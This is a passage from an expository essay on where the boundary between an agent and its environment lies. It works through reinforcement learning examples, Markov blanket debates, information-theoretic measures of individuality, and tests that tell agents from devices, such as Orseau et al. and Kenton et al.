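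The last experiment is closer to Otto's notebook. As the agent moved, it left a trail that slowly faded. It got no reward for leaving or following the trail, but agents with 256 weights and a trail did at least as well as larger agents without one. The evidence was weaker for agents with 400 weights. The researchers didn't test neural networks in this setting because the standard method couldn't learn a good policy when the surroundings kept changing.

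Martin and colleagues conclude that memory can extend across the line between agent and environment, but their experiments don't require us to move the line. They counted only the weights as the agent's capacity and treated the trail as something the agent observed. If we moved the line to include the trail, it would no longer reduce the memory the agent needs, because it would be part of that memory. Similarly, if Ruth pulls out the lining of each coat pocket after searching it for the keys, we can say either that she needs less memory or that she has given herself more. Which description we choose doesn't affect how well her search goes.

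### A line that moves with skill

The best place for the line may also change over a person's life. If it shifts with practice, as Gupta suggests, the answer to the driving exercise could depend on the driver's experience. A learner decides how far to press the clutch, then observes whether the car moves or stalls. After ten years, she just decides to pull away. On ice, or in an unfamiliar hired car, she may go back to thinking about how far to press each pedal.

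Sam's example suggests why such a shift can be harmless. Suppose treatment makes his hands so steady that he hits the wall only once in a thousand trips. The narrow road is then worth 0.999 × 10 − 0.001 × 100 = 9.89 if the tremor is in the environment, while the best possible result is still 10 if the tremor is in the agent. The narrow road is the better choice under both descriptions, and its value is nearly the same, so we lose very little by treating "drive down the narrow road" as a single action that always works. When he hit the wall one time in ten, the same simplification would have led him to choose the wrong road and lose an average of 6 a trip.

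Someone who has used a white cane for years may be in a similar position. As long as the cane reliably moves as she intends and lets her feel what it touches, we can usually describe her actions and observations as happening at its tip. This description is convenient, but it would stop being so if the cane started to bend, and it doesn't show that the cane has become part of her.

### Calling someone irrational

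Calling people irrational usually means that they could have done better by their own standards. The best possible result depends on where the line between agent and environment is drawn, so whether they count as irrational depends on it too. Ruth refuses to keep biscuits in the house because she knows she would eat them. If her craving is part of her environment, this is as sensible as Sam's choice of the wide road. If the craving is part of the agent, she falls short of the best possible result, because an agent without this weakness could keep biscuits for visitors and not eat them.

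These verdicts don't contradict each other, because they compare Sam with different agents. If he wants advice about how to get home tonight, we should treat the tremor as part of his environment, since he can't get rid of it by then. His doctor has a reason to look at the other column, because the difference between the best results, 10 − 5 = 5, is the most that a cure could be worth to him on each trip. Similarly, a device that warned him before he set out whenever the tremor was going to strike would be worth up to 9.5 − 5 = 4.5 a trip. But the results he could get with a cure or perfect foresight aren't evidence that he chose badly without them.

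If we can move the line freely, we could also make any choice count as rational. Suppose Sam knows the odds but takes the narrow road because he can't resist a short cut. We could put his love of short cuts in the environment along with his tremor. If his love of short cuts always overrides his decision to take the wide road, an average of −1 is the best the remaining agent can do, and he is perfectly rational again. If we kept moving parts of people into the environment, we could make everyone rational by leaving the agent with nothing to decide.

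Comparisons between two policies that Sam could really follow are more reliable, because each policy's average return is the same wherever we draw the line. The narrow road is therefore worse than the wide one by 6 in both columns of the table. Jiang's own guarantees similarly replace the usual optimal value with a target that is defined by the functions the learner can represent and doesn't change when the boundary moves.

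For a computer program, we can list those functions. Nobody has such a list for a person, so we have to find out what Sam can do. If he switches to the wide road as soon as someone offers him £1 to take it, that is good evidence that he could have taken it all along. In that case, choosing the narrow road was a mistake, whether we count the tremor as part of him or as part of his environment.

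## Can the boundary be found from statistical dependence alone?

So far, whoever described Ruth or Sam had to choose where the agent ended. A calculation that located the boundary would remove that choice. Ideally, it could pick out the people from a record of everything that happens in a street. Several researchers have tried to find boundaries by looking at which things depend statistically on which others.

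### Markov blankets

Suppose Ruth is indoors and can see a window pane but not the sky. It is as likely to be raining as not. The pane is wet nine times in ten when it rains and one time in ten when it doesn't. She believes that it is raining with probability 0.8 if the pane is wet and 0.2 if it is dry. Her belief depends on the weather, because she believes in rain 74 per cent of the time when it is raining and 26 per cent of the time when it is not. But once we know that the pane is wet, the probability of her belief is 0.8 whatever the weather. The pane is then a Markov blanket, a set of variables which, once known, makes what is inside it independent of what is outside:

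p(inside, outside | blanket) = p(inside | blanket) × p(outside | blanket)

Judea Pearl introduced the term "Markov blanket" in 1988 for networks in which arrows run from causes to effects. The smallest blanket of a variable in such a network usually consists of its direct causes, its direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects.

The neuroscientist Karl Friston uses Markov blankets to mark the boundaries of living things. They are part of his free energy principle, according to which living things persist by keeping what they sense predictable. He divides the blanket into sensory variables, which the inside does not directly influence, and active variables, which the outside does not directly influence. *A Mathematical Walkthrough and Discussion of the Free Energy Principle* (2021) gives the example of a bacterium. Its ribosomes are inside, and its blanket includes the cell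 membrane and the flagella it swims with.

Sensory variables correspond to observations in reinforcement learning, and active variables to actions. If we could find Ruth's blanket, we would also have the agent's boundary.

### A statistical tool or a physical edge?

In *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues (2022) argue that Friston and his followers mistakenly treat a tool for inference as a physical boundary. Pearl's Markov blankets are part of a scientist's model and show which variables the scientist can ignore, whereas Friston's are supposed to be part of the organism itself. Bruineberg and colleagues think this move needs further assumptions, and that the conclusions about where organisms end depend on those assumptions rather than on the mathematics.

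One of their examples is a simulation from Friston's 2013 paper *Life as we know it*, in which particles move through a thick fluid and affect one another at short range. Friston let them settle, recorded which particles affected which electrochemically, and labelled the eight most densely connected ones as internal. Their blanket was a layer of particles around them, rather like a cell membrane. But Friston had to decide how many particles to count as internal, and he ignored the mechanical forces between them. Since the particles affected only their neighbours, it is unsurprising that the blanket surrounded the eight he had picked. Bruineberg and colleagues point out that, in general, we can find a blanket only after choosing something to be inside it.

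Even then, the blanket may include the wrong things. When a doctor taps a patient's knee with a hammer, neurons in the spinal cord fire and the leg kicks. The same neurons fire when the patient's brain sends a command to kick. Suppose the tap and the command are independent and each happens half the time. If we know only that the neurons fired, the probability that the brain sent a command is 0.5/0.75, or two-thirds. If we then learn that the hammer struck, it falls to a half. Because the hammer strike changes this probability even when we know what the neurons did, it has to be in the blanket of the brain's command, which makes the doctor's hammer part of the patient's boundary. We could instead count the spinal neurons as internal and the leg's movement as active, but the same problem would arise if someone else kicked the leg, because that kick would be in the blanket.

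Having a blanket also doesn't make something an agent. The blog post *understanding agency through markov blankets* observes that a rock has reasonably clear boundaries that outlast those of living things. A reader replied that a hammer would destroy the rock's blanket, whereas a person hit with a hammer would be injured but still exist. This may be a real difference between people and rocks, but it concerns how they respond to damage, and both have blankets before they are hit.

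Kiefer and Hohwy, in *Bayesian realism and structural representation*, deny that treating blankets as real features of the world is a mistake. Another commentary on the paper argues that we should not expect a general theory of agents to supply a single boundary, and that needing extra assumptions does not make a boundary arbitrary.

Andy Clark had already defended a similar view against Hohwy, who thinks the mind's boundary lies at the sensory receptors and in the spinal cord. In *How to Knit Your Own Markov Blanket*, Clark argues that the blankets of living things provide "neither a unique nor a stationary boundary". A liver cell has a blanket and so does the liver. A caterpillar's blanket changes drastically when it becomes a butterfly, but the animal survives. Clark concludes that we should identify a persisting agent with a process that keeps rebuilding its boundaries, and that which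 of its many blankets matter depends on what we want to explain.

These replies make it reasonable to describe people with Markov blankets, but accepting them means we can't use blankets alone to locate the agent. If Ruth has hundreds of blankets, and which one matters depends on our interests, we still have to choose which one to treat as the agent's boundary.

### Why feedback causes trouble

The equation might not hold for a living thing. Suppose Ruth hums or stays silent at random each second. A second later, there is an echo in the room and a memory in her head of whatever she did. Her mouth is the only connection between the two, but it isn't a blanket, because by the time the echo arrives it is already doing something else. Given what it is doing now, an echo of a hum has a probability of 1/2, and so does a memory of one. The two always match, so they occur together with a probability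 of 1/2, not the 1/4 we would get if they were independent.

We can fix this example by adding the previous second to the blanket. More generally, suppose inside and outside start out independent and affect each other only through sensory and active variables that obey Friston's rules. Inside and outside are then independent given the whole history of those variables, because the probability of everything that happens splits into one factor for the inside and one for the outside. This split is close to the one between policy and environment in reinforcement learning. But a complete history of observations and actions is very different from a physical edge we could find by examining Ruth at one moment.

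In *Recurrent, nonequilibrium systems and the Markov blanket assumption* (2022), Aguilera and Buckley argue that the idea of a Markov blanket comes from networks without loops or time. Living things and their surroundings constantly affect each other, which creates dependencies throughout the system. Blankets should therefore be very unusual. *Knitting a Markov blanket is hard when you are out-of-equilibrium* (2022) makes a similar case with two standard models from physics.

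Earlier work on the free energy principle claimed that certain systems with sparse coupling, in which each part directly affects only a few others, have Markov blankets. Aguilera and colleagues showed that sparse coupling does not guarantee a blanket. Heins and Da Costa (2022), in *Sparse coupling and Markov blankets*, accept this and work out exactly when sparse coupling does produce a blanket in systems that settle into a steady state where the variables follow a bell-shaped distribution. They leave open whether realistic models meet those conditions. So we can't assume that a person has a blanket at any given moment just because skin separates most of the body from the world.

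### An agent that changes direction

Sam Eisenstat, a researcher who studies the theory of agents, raised a different problem, which his colleague Abram Demski published. Suppose we model Ruth's street with a variable for each place at each moment, recording what is there. Ruth walks to the corner and looks at the queue outside café A. If it is short, she turns left to café A, and if it is long, she turns right to café B. We now want a set of variables with Ruth on one side and everything else on the other:

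| Places we count as inside after the corner | If she turns left | If she turns right |
|---|---|---|
| Left turning only | contains Ruth | misses Ruth |
| Right turning only | misses Ruth | contains Ruth |
| Both turnings | contains Ruth and an empty pavement | contains Ruth and an empty pavement |

None of these sets always contains all of Ruth and nothing else. A blanket depends on the probabilities in the model, which are set before anyone knows the values of the variables, so we can't choose the blanket after seeing which way she goes. Unlike a rock that stays put or a planet on a predictable path, anything that moves in response to what it senses has this problem, and that includes nearly everything we would call an agent.

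We could instead give the model a variable for Ruth herself, wherever she is, but we would have to identify her first, which is what the Markov blanket was meant to do. Demski concluded that Markov blankets could not define the boundaries of agents.

John Wentworth replied that a blanket doesn't have to be a set of places. It can be any random variable that, once known, makes one collection of variables independent of another. We could use "the temperature of Ruth's skin" and "the light reaching Ruth's eyes", whose values depend on what is happening in whichever turning she takes. Both are complicated functions of the whole street, but they are still variables, so we can ask whether knowing them makes Ruth's insides independent of everything else. Demski accepted that the argument had wrongly assumed that a blanket must fit neatly into the underlying causal model, and withdrew the conclusion.

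However, the reply gives up a useful way to tell observations from actions. When a blanket is a set of places in a causal model, we can follow the arrows to see what enters Ruth and what leaves her. "The light reaching Ruth's eyes" has no arrows in a model of places, so we can't automatically tell whether it is an observation or an action. We might recover the directions by building a second causal model whose variables include Ruth's eyes and matching it to the model of the street, but someone would have to supply that second model.

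Wentworth also accepted that a blanket alone leaves out something about where the agent is. Demski put it slightly differently, saying that we can know the conditions at the surface of someone's skin form a blanket without knowing where the skin is. If we search for Ruth by trying every function of the street, we will find far too many blankets. A variable that records everything outside her is trivially one, since nothing about the outside remains uncertain once we know its value. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025) addresses the search for blankets that change over time, but any such search must restrict what can count as a blanket.

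Demski's argument was mainly a response to Andrew Critch, who had proposed defining boundaries as "directed" Markov blankets. Critch divides the world into an interior, a passive part of the boundary that takes in influences from outside, an active part that acts on the world, and the environment. The division can depend on the state of the world, so it can follow Ruth to either café. Critch also measures how much information leaks past the boundary instead of requiring that none does. This suits people better than strict independence, because small influences always bypass their senses. But we would have to decide how much leakage to allow, and a higher limit would let more boundaries qualify.

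### How well a system predicts itself

In *The information theory of individuality*, Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2020) start from persistence instead of separation. They think of an individual as a collection of things that carries information from its past into its future. They want a method people could use to find life on another planet without knowing what it looks like, so the method can't rely on membranes or genes.

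Let S be the present state of a system, E the state of its environment and S′ the system's next state. The information that S and E together provide about S′ is I(S′; S, E), measured in bits. One bit is enough to settle a question with two equally likely answers. We can split this total in two ways:

| Split | Credited to the system | Credited to the environment |
|---|---|---|
| System first | I(S′; S) | I(S′; E \| S) |
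| Environment first | I(S′; S \| E) | I(S′; E) |

In the system-first split, everything that the system's own state could have predicted is attributed to the system, and only what the environment adds is attributed to the environment. The environment-first split does the opposite. The two entries in each row add up to the same total.

The splits can disagree completely. Suppose Ruth follows the rule "repeat if rewarded, otherwise switch", and each of her two cafés serves a good cup half the time. Let S be 0 if she last went to café A and 1 if she went to café B, and let E be 0 for a good cup and 1 for a bad one. Her next café is then S XOR E, which is 1 when exactly one of S and E is 1:

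| Last café (S) | Last cup (E) | Next café (S′) |
|---|---|---|
| A (0) | good (0) | A (0) |
| A (0) | bad (1) | B (1) |
| B (1) | good (0) | B (1) |
| B (1) | bad (1) | A (0) |

S and E are independent fair bits that together determine S′, so there is one bit of information about S′ to divide between them. If we know only her last café, the next is still equally likely to be A or B, so I(S′; S) = 0. Once we also learn about the cup, the next café is certain, so I(S′; E | S) = 1. The system-first split therefore attributes the whole bit to the environment.

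If we start with the cup, we again learn nothing about the next café, so I(S′; E) = 0. If we then learn the last café, we know the next one, so I(S′; S | E) = 1. The environment-first split therefore assigns the whole bit to Ruth. *The Information Theory of Individuality* (2014), an earlier version of the work, mentions XOR as the standard example of a case where neither the system nor the environment predicts much alone.

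The splits also disagree when system and environment carry the same information. Suppose Ruth's body clock always agrees with the daylight, and we can use either one to predict whether she will be awake in twelve hours. The system-first split attributes the whole bit of information to her clock, while the environment-first split attributes it to the daylight. The numbers would be the same whether the clock or the light was waking her, so we would have to put her in a dark room to find out which it was.

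Krakauer and colleagues treat the disagreement as a sign that there are different kinds of individual. They call I(S′; S) organismal individuality and I(S′; S | E) colonial individuality, and they expect the colonial kind in microbes that regulate themselves through constant interaction with their surroundings. Ruth's choice of café scores 0 for organismal individuality and 1 for colonial individuality. They also divide the information into four parts: what only the system provides, what only the environment provides, what either would provide, and what only the two together provide. All the information in Ruth's café rule comes from the two together, while either alone would provide all the information in her body clock. Researchers still dispute the formulas for this division.

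To find a boundary, we would need to try different choices of S. *A coarse-graining account of individuality* points out that there are 2ⁿ − 2 ways to divide n variables into a system and an environment, which is more than a billion for 30 variables. The 2014 version suggested enlarging the system until adding more variables no longer improves how well it predicts its own future. But both measures of individuality never fall as the system grows. If Ruth's choices carry one bit from each day to the next, and her brother's choices in another city carry one independent bit, Ruth and her brother together score 2.

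I(S′; E | S) measures how far the environment determines the system, and it can rise or fall when we enlarge the system. Suppose Ruth's gut microbes provide three bits of information to the rest of her body each day and receive one bit from elsewhere. Including them removes three bits of outside influence and adds one, so the enlarged system is more self-contained. Including the café might remove one bit and add ten, because so many other people affect it. Although the measure seems to favour a sensible boundary in these cases, it is lowest for the whole world, which has no environment.

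Krakauer and colleagues accept in the 2020 version that their measures of individuality can't find precise boundaries without a penalty for size. *Information dynamics and the emergence of high-order individuality in ecosystems* uses a stricter rule. A group of species counts as an individual if it predicts its own future better than any of its parts does and adding anything to it makes the prediction worse. Such a rule can pick out a boundary only if it scores predictions in a way that doesn't automatically favour larger systems. The choice of scoring rule or penalty therefore helps determine where the individual ends.

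### Changing things instead of watching them

*Individuality from information and intervention* (Doubrovinski, November 2026) presents a related theory that relies on interventions, which are deliberate changes to one part of a system. Doubrovinski proposed the approach and directed the work, while the AI model Claude wrote the definitions, proofs and text. The theory applies to cellular automata such as the Game of Life, which are grids of cells that follow a fixed rule. It replaces probabilities with algorithmic information, the length of the shortest program that computes one thing from another.

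An individual's history is a lineage, a series of regions, one for each time step. The contents of consecutive regions must almost determine each other, and most changes to an earlier region must be recoverable from the later ones. Two lineages are separate if changes to one leave almost no trace in the other.

Interventions matter because two exact copies have the same contents whether or not changing one would affect the other. Suppose each cell in a row holds two bits. The first bits contain the same pattern at two places, and the second bits are all zero. Under one rule, nothing ever changes. Under another, the first bits stay put and the second bits move one cell to the right at each step. Both rules produce the same history, since the second bits are all zero. But if we alter the second bits in the cells of the left-hand pattern, the alteration reaches the right-hand pattern only under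 the second rule.

We couldn't work out whether the patterns can affect each other from any measure of what happened in that history. We could find out by watching many histories with different starting points, but a person has only one history. Doubrovinski also proves that it isn't enough to know which changes make a difference where, so we need to know how much information about the changes arrives.

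The main example is the parity rule, under which a cell on a square grid becomes black if an odd number of its four neighbours are black. If the grid starts with one black cell, that cell is white after one step and its four neighbours are black. After two steps, the only black cells are those two squares above, below, left and right of the original cell, because every cell in between had an even number of black neighbours. Larger patterns spread in the same four directions. Doubrovinski proves that any pattern in a square with sides of q cells splits into four separate individuals by step q. They are exact copies of the original whenever the number of steps is a power of two and at least q. For example, a 4-by-4 pattern has split into four individuals by step 4, and they are exact copies at steps 4, 8 and 16.

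However, the theory does not identify a preferred boundary around the original pattern. To look for one, Doubrovinski tests whether changes inside a square reach a descendant in full while changes in a thin border around it do not. For a 4-by-4 square and its eastward descendant, a border one cell wide passed no information to the descendant at steps 8, 16, 24 and 32, but as much as 12 bits at other steps. The result is the same for every square of that size, including an empty one, because the parity rule copies everything identically. We can therefore use the theory to trace what becomes of a region we have picked, but under this rule it doesn't favour one square over another.

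Doubrovinski thinks a rule with preferred boundaries would need membranes that repair themselves. Constructing such a rule is still an open problem, related to theories that define living things by how they produce and maintain their own parts.

### Food, microbes and spectacles

A human body is much harder to separate from its surroundings than a pattern on a grid. When Ruth eats a sandwich, some of its molecules become part of her, so the set of particles that makes up Ruth keeps changing. Friston says that a candle flame can't have a Markov blanket because its molecules scatter almost at once, whereas the surface of a cell can. But cells also replace their material. In 1999, Aguado-Velasco and Bretscher estimated that the slime mould *Dictyostelium* replaces its entire outer membrane every four to ten minutes.

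Wentworth's kind of blanket still works here, because "the state of Ruth's gut lining" remains the same variable whichever molecules the lining contains. The blanket has to include her gut and lungs as well as her senses, since caffeine bypasses the senses, but it is a plausible boundary for Ruth's body.

The information theory of individuality also allows for the replacement of molecules if we describe Ruth by things like her memories and her temperature. But I(S′; S) can't be greater than the uncertainty in S′, so a temperature that her body always keeps at 37°C contributes nothing. A stone that is equally often warm and cold, and stays that way for days at a time, contributes nearly one bit from hour to hour. The sweating and shivering that keep Ruth's temperature steady vary, but largely with the weather. So this kind of stability, which seems typical of living things, adds little to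 the measure.

Doubrovinski compares gradual replacement to the ship of Theseus, whose planks are replaced one by one. If someone stores the old planks and builds a second ship from them, the theory says that one individual has become two, and that there is no further fact about which is the original. The theory also allows a lineage to change completely as long as it does so gradually, so Ruth could remain one individual while replacing most of her molecules.

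The test for a lineage is harder to apply to Ruth. It covers every possible way of filling a region, and at least three-quarters of these changes must be recoverable later. That makes sense on a grid, but almost any random rearrangement of Ruth's atoms would kill her. Even if we allowed only mild changes, a healthy body would remove the traces of many of them. A graze on her knee heals, and a month later nobody can tell. To apply the theory to people, we would have to say which changes count and how much of them the body must preserve.

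Krakauer and colleagues cite estimates that a human body contains about 30 trillion human cells and 37 trillion microbes, so we need to ask whether Ruth's microbes are part of her. Each bacterium in her gut has its own membrane, and we could draw a larger blanket around Ruth with or without her bacteria. For Clark, the right choice depends on whether we are explaining her digestion or her conversation. Krakauer and colleagues also allow individuals to contain other individuals. In Doubrovinski's theory, a single bacterium would probably count as separate from Ruth, because we could learn very little about a change to it by examining the rest of her body.

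If Ruth wears spectacles, we could draw the boundary at the front of the lenses or at her eyes. Clark accepts both boundaries and notes that lost spectacles fall outside the limits of what their owner can use as evidence. By Krakauer and colleagues' measures, adding the spectacles to Ruth can't lower her individuality, but neither can adding her wardrobe. Intervening separates Ruth from her spectacles more clearly. If someone scratches a lens, the scratch stays on the lens and may affect what Ruth sees all day, but we couldn't reconstruct its shape by examining her that evening.

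The same difficulty arises inside the body. Sam's boundary could run through the nerves that carry commands to his hands, or around the hands themselves. With either boundary, the inside and outside might be independent given a complete history of what crossed it. In that case, we could not use independence alone to decide whether his tremor belongs to the agent.

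## What tests could tell an agent from something that is not one?

Drawing a boundary between Ruth and her surroundings, whether with a Markov blanket or just by choosing one, doesn't show that what lies inside is an agent, since a rock has a boundary too. Fitting the reinforcement learning format doesn't show it either, because even a thermostat fits. Several researchers have proposed stricter tests, which a person should pass and a rock should fail. They all draw on Dennett's intentional stance, the strategy of predicting a system's behaviour by attributing beliefs and desires to it.

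### Does a goal predict the behaviour better than a rule?

Newton's laws directly predict the path of a falling stone, whereas saying that the stone wants to reach the ground leaves its curved path unexplained. A thermostat is harder to classify, because "turn on the heating when the room is colder than the setting" and "keep the room close to the setting" are about equally simple and both predict what it does. It is much simpler to say that a neural network that plays Go well wants to win than to list all the numbers that determine its moves.

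Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn this comparison into a calculation. They start with a record of a system's inputs and outputs. A device description is a rule that gives the probability of each output directly from the history. An agent description consists of a reward and a model of the environment, and it predicts that the system will usually take the action that leads to the most reward. The observer lists the possible devices and the possible goals, gives each a prior probability, and works out how probable the recorded outputs are under each one. Let D be the average of these probabilities over all the devices, weighted by their priors, and G the same average over all the goals. If the observer starts with even odds, Bayes' rule gives

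P(agent | behaviour) = G / (G + D)

Suppose Ruth crosses a paved square, moving one slab at a time in any of four directions, and we record ten moves. If she moves at random, the probability of any particular path is 4⁻¹⁰, or about one in a million. Now suppose she is heading for one of 100 slabs, all equally likely, and makes the best move nine times in ten. The probability of a direct path to one of them is 0.01 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.0035. Such a path is therefore about 3,700 times more probable if she has a goal than if she moves at random, even after allowing for the 100 possible goals.

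Random movement is a weak rival, however. Another possible device picks one of the four directions at the start and moves that way nine times in ten, with the other three directions sharing the remaining tenth. The table compares the three descriptions on a straight path and on a path that goes round a flower bed:

| Description | Ten moves to the right | Seven moves to the right and three up |
|---|---|---|
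| Moves at random | 0.00000095 | 0.00000095 |
| Keeps to one direction | 0.087 | 0.0000044 |
| Heads for one of 100 slabs | 0.0035 | 0.0035 |

The device that keeps to one direction predicts the straight path 25 times better than the goal does, but the goal predicts the path round the flower bed nearly 800 times better than the device does. A reward of zero for everything fits any behaviour, but it predicts these paths no better than random movement does, because it gives the agent no reason to prefer one direction over another.

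Orseau and colleagues tried their method on a triangle that they moved around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. Their devices responded only to the kind of square in front of the triangle and to its last move. Their agents knew the whole map and wanted to reach one of the balloons. The scores below are the negative logarithms of the probabilities, so lower is better, and each point of difference multiplies the odds by about 2.7:

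| What the triangle did | Device score | Agent score |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Turned whenever it met a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Went straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Reached a balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

When the triangle went straight to a balloon, the odds were more than 900 to 1 that it was an agent. It was also classified as an agent when it took nearly twice as many steps as it needed, because that balloon was hard to reach and a simple device would have been unlikely to get there. Random movement was classified as a device with probability 0.92, but neither the agent nor the device description explained it well, since guessing each move with probability 1/4 would have scored 138.6, better than both.

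On another path, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards a different one. An agent with a single goal scored 92.1 on this path, much worse than the device's 64.5. The agent's score improved to 30.3 when the researchers allowed it to change goals occasionally. Allowing for such changes matters when judging people. If Ruth sets off for a café, remembers a letter and turns back to the postbox, she looks like a very poor agent to an observer who assumes she has only one goal.

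The best evidence that Ruth has a goal comes from the days when something gets in her way. Her usual walk to work is weak evidence, because the rule "left at the bank, right at the church" predicts it as well as a desire for coffee does. But if roadworks close the street and she reaches the same café by another route, only the desire for coffee predicts where she ends up.

The result also depends on which devices the observer considers. The devices in the grid had no map and almost no memory. Orseau and colleagues also discuss a list of every device that a computer program could implement, with higher priors for shorter programs. Some of these programs contain a map, a goal and a method of planning, so describing Ruth as a device instead of an agent adds little more than the length of a planning program to the description. The reverse is nearly true as well, because we can turn any fixed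 rule into a goal by giving a reward of 1 for obeying it, as Armstrong and Mindermann did with the perfect maximiser who eats cake. With this list, neither description can become far more probable than the other, however long we watch.

One remedy is to penalise programs for the time they take as well as for their length, which counts heavily against a device that plans. But Orseau and colleagues point out that everything may then look like an agent, because their method does not count the time agents spend planning. They suggest lowering the agents' priors to compensate. Choosing the right size for this correction seems to require already having a view about which things are agents. Orseau and colleagues accept that the answer is subjective and depends on what the observer knows.

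### Would the behaviour change if its effects changed?

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) argue that we should not judge whether a system is an agent only by what it actually does. Their example is a rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe, and so is perfectly suited to the goal of stopping the water. They also object that comparing descriptions is uninformative when a system has very few possible behaviours. If Ruth makes a single choice between yes and no, for example, "yes" is already as short as a description can be.

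"Discovering Agents" proposes that an agent is a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A rock blocking a pipe would stay the same size if the pipe were wider, but a plumber who wanted to stop the water would fetch a bigger rock.

One test of whether an action is a decision is whether the person would act differently if they knew the action would have a different effect. Ruth takes an umbrella on wet mornings because it keeps her dry, and she would leave it at home if she knew it leaked, so taking it is a decision. Her knee-jerk reflex is not a decision, because her leg would still kick if she knew it was going to knock over a vase.

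To make the idea precise, Kenton and colleagues use two kinds of variable. An ordinary variable records what happens on one occasion. A mechanism variable records how an ordinary variable depends on its causes. In their main example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares and chooses to go left or right. The floor is icy, so it ends up on the side it chose only three times in four. The cheese is on the right nine times in ten. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. We can change either the cheese or the ice:

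| Situation | Chance of cheese if it chooses right | Chance of cheese if it chooses left |
|---|---|---|
| As described | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Cheese is on the right only one time in ten | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Mouse slips to the wrong side three times in four | 0.3 | 0.7 |

The ordinary variables are the mouse's choice, its position and whether it gets the cheese. The mechanism variables are the mouse's rule for choosing, the slipperiness of the ice and the usual place of the cheese. If the mouse wants the cheese, it should switch from right to left after a change to either the ice or the cheese's usual place. The experimenter must keep the new arrangement for many trials so that the mouse can find out about the change. Moving the cheese once, without the mouse knowing, would show nothing about its rule.

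The first algorithm draws a diagram of what affects what. It takes two variables at a time, holds all the others fixed, and varies the first to see whether the second changes. If so, it draws an arrow from the first to the second. In the mouse example, it draws arrows to the mouse's rule from both the ice and the cheese's location.

The algorithm then looks for what the mouse wants for its own sake, by marking some of the arrows between mechanisms as terminal. An arrow from the cheese to the mouse's rule is terminal if it meets two conditions:

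- The mouse still responds to the place of the cheese when getting the cheese has no further effects.
- The mouse stops responding when its choice has no effect on anything.

The arrow from the ice fails the first condition. If the mouse were equally likely to get the cheese wherever it ended up, it would have no reason to care how slippery the floor was.

A second algorithm uses the finished diagram to identify the agents. A variable is a decision if a terminal arrow leads to its mechanism, and a utility, something an agent values for its own sake, if a terminal arrow leads from its mechanism. Decisions and utilities connected by terminal arrows belong to the same agent. Here the algorithm finds one agent, which chooses a direction in order to get cheese.

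We can do the same for Ruth's umbrella, with variables for taking it, staying dry and being comfortable at work. If wet clothes stopped making her uncomfortable, she would no longer care whether umbrellas leaked. So staying dry is only a means to comfort, which is the utility.

Kenton and colleagues prove that their algorithms give the right answer under certain assumptions, including that every agent responds optimally to each change and that the experimenter can make each variable depend on its causes in any way. Nobody responds optimally to every change, and an experimenter could not control the variables that completely. Under weaker conditions the algorithms still find a person's decisions, but they may also label other things as decisions. We can replace the experiments with thought experiments, as I did when I predicted how Ruth would respond to a leaking umbrella, but a thought experiment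 only draws out what we already believe about her.

According to Kenton and colleagues, the method reliably classifies humans as agents, because people usually adapt when told that their actions have new consequences. But it tests individual behaviours rather than whole people. In Ben-Artzi and colleagues' experiments, for example, people's choice of colour might pass the test, while their bias towards one side, which they knew to be irrelevant, might fail.

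### How long does a system have to adapt?

Adams's rats show why the timing of the test matters. In a short test after the poison, pressing the lever looks like a decision only in the rats with little practice. But if the well-practised rats had gone on getting pellets they no longer wanted when they pressed, they would presumably have stopped too. Similarly, if Ruth's café moved, her habit of turning left might take a week to fade, so her left turn would fail the test on Monday but pass it by the end of the month.

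Even the knee-jerk reflex might pass the test over evolutionary time. It helps people stay upright, and if it had made our ancestors fall over, evolution would probably have given us a different one. Kenton and colleagues treat a thermostat similarly. If someone altered the heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would carry on as before, so it isn't an agent. But designers who knew about the altered heater would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. They also count the training of a reinforcement learning system as an agent, but generally not the policy once learning has stopped. By that standard, the trained Go network is not an agent, although Orseau and colleagues use it as an example of something we naturally describe as having a goal.

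If we include evolution, the agent behind the kick is Ruth's leg together with millions of years of natural selection. That agent is far bigger than anything we would normally call a person.

### Which variables are in the model?

The result also depends on what we choose to measure. Kenton and colleagues illustrate this with a thermometer that someone builds from a blueprint. The same algorithms give three different answers, depending on which variables the model contains:

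| Variables in the model | Decision | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint, thermometer, correct reading | blueprint | correct reading |
| Thermometer, correct reading | thermometer | correct reading |
| Blueprint, thermometer | blueprint | thermometer |

If people adopted a different temperature scale, the designer would change the blueprint, and the thermometer would be made differently. A model that omits the blueprint attributes this change to the thermometer. Similarly, if Ruth's train leaves earlier, she sets her alarm earlier. If we record only when the alarm rings and whether she catches the train, the ringing counts as a decision aimed at catching the train. Kenton and colleagues regard all three answers about the thermometer as reasonable, since somebody did decide to produce that kind of thermometer. But to tell whether the agent was Ruth or her clock, we would have to include her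 setting the alarm in the model.

The number of agents found can also depend on what the model includes. In one example, a learner has two parts: a critic that predicts how much reward each action will bring, and an actor that uses those predictions to choose actions. If the model includes the critic's predictions, the algorithms find two agents, because the critic tries to predict accurately and the actor tries to choose what the critic rates highly. If the model includes only the action and its results, they find one. Barto's account of animals also has a critic that predicts reward, so a detailed model of Ruth's brain might contain several agents, while a model of her daily life might contain only Ruth.

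Kenton and colleagues' algorithms can also mistake two agents for one when both want exactly the same thing. In their example, a human and a robot share a utility, and the algorithms wrongly assign all the decisions to a single agent. If Ruth and her brother entered a quiz and cared only about their joint score, the algorithms could treat them as one agent too.

### Can we interpret internal states as beliefs?

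So far, we have looked only at a system's behaviour. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, also consider its internal state. They assume we know exactly how that state changes, and check whether we can consistently interpret the system's states as beliefs and its outputs as the best actions given those beliefs.

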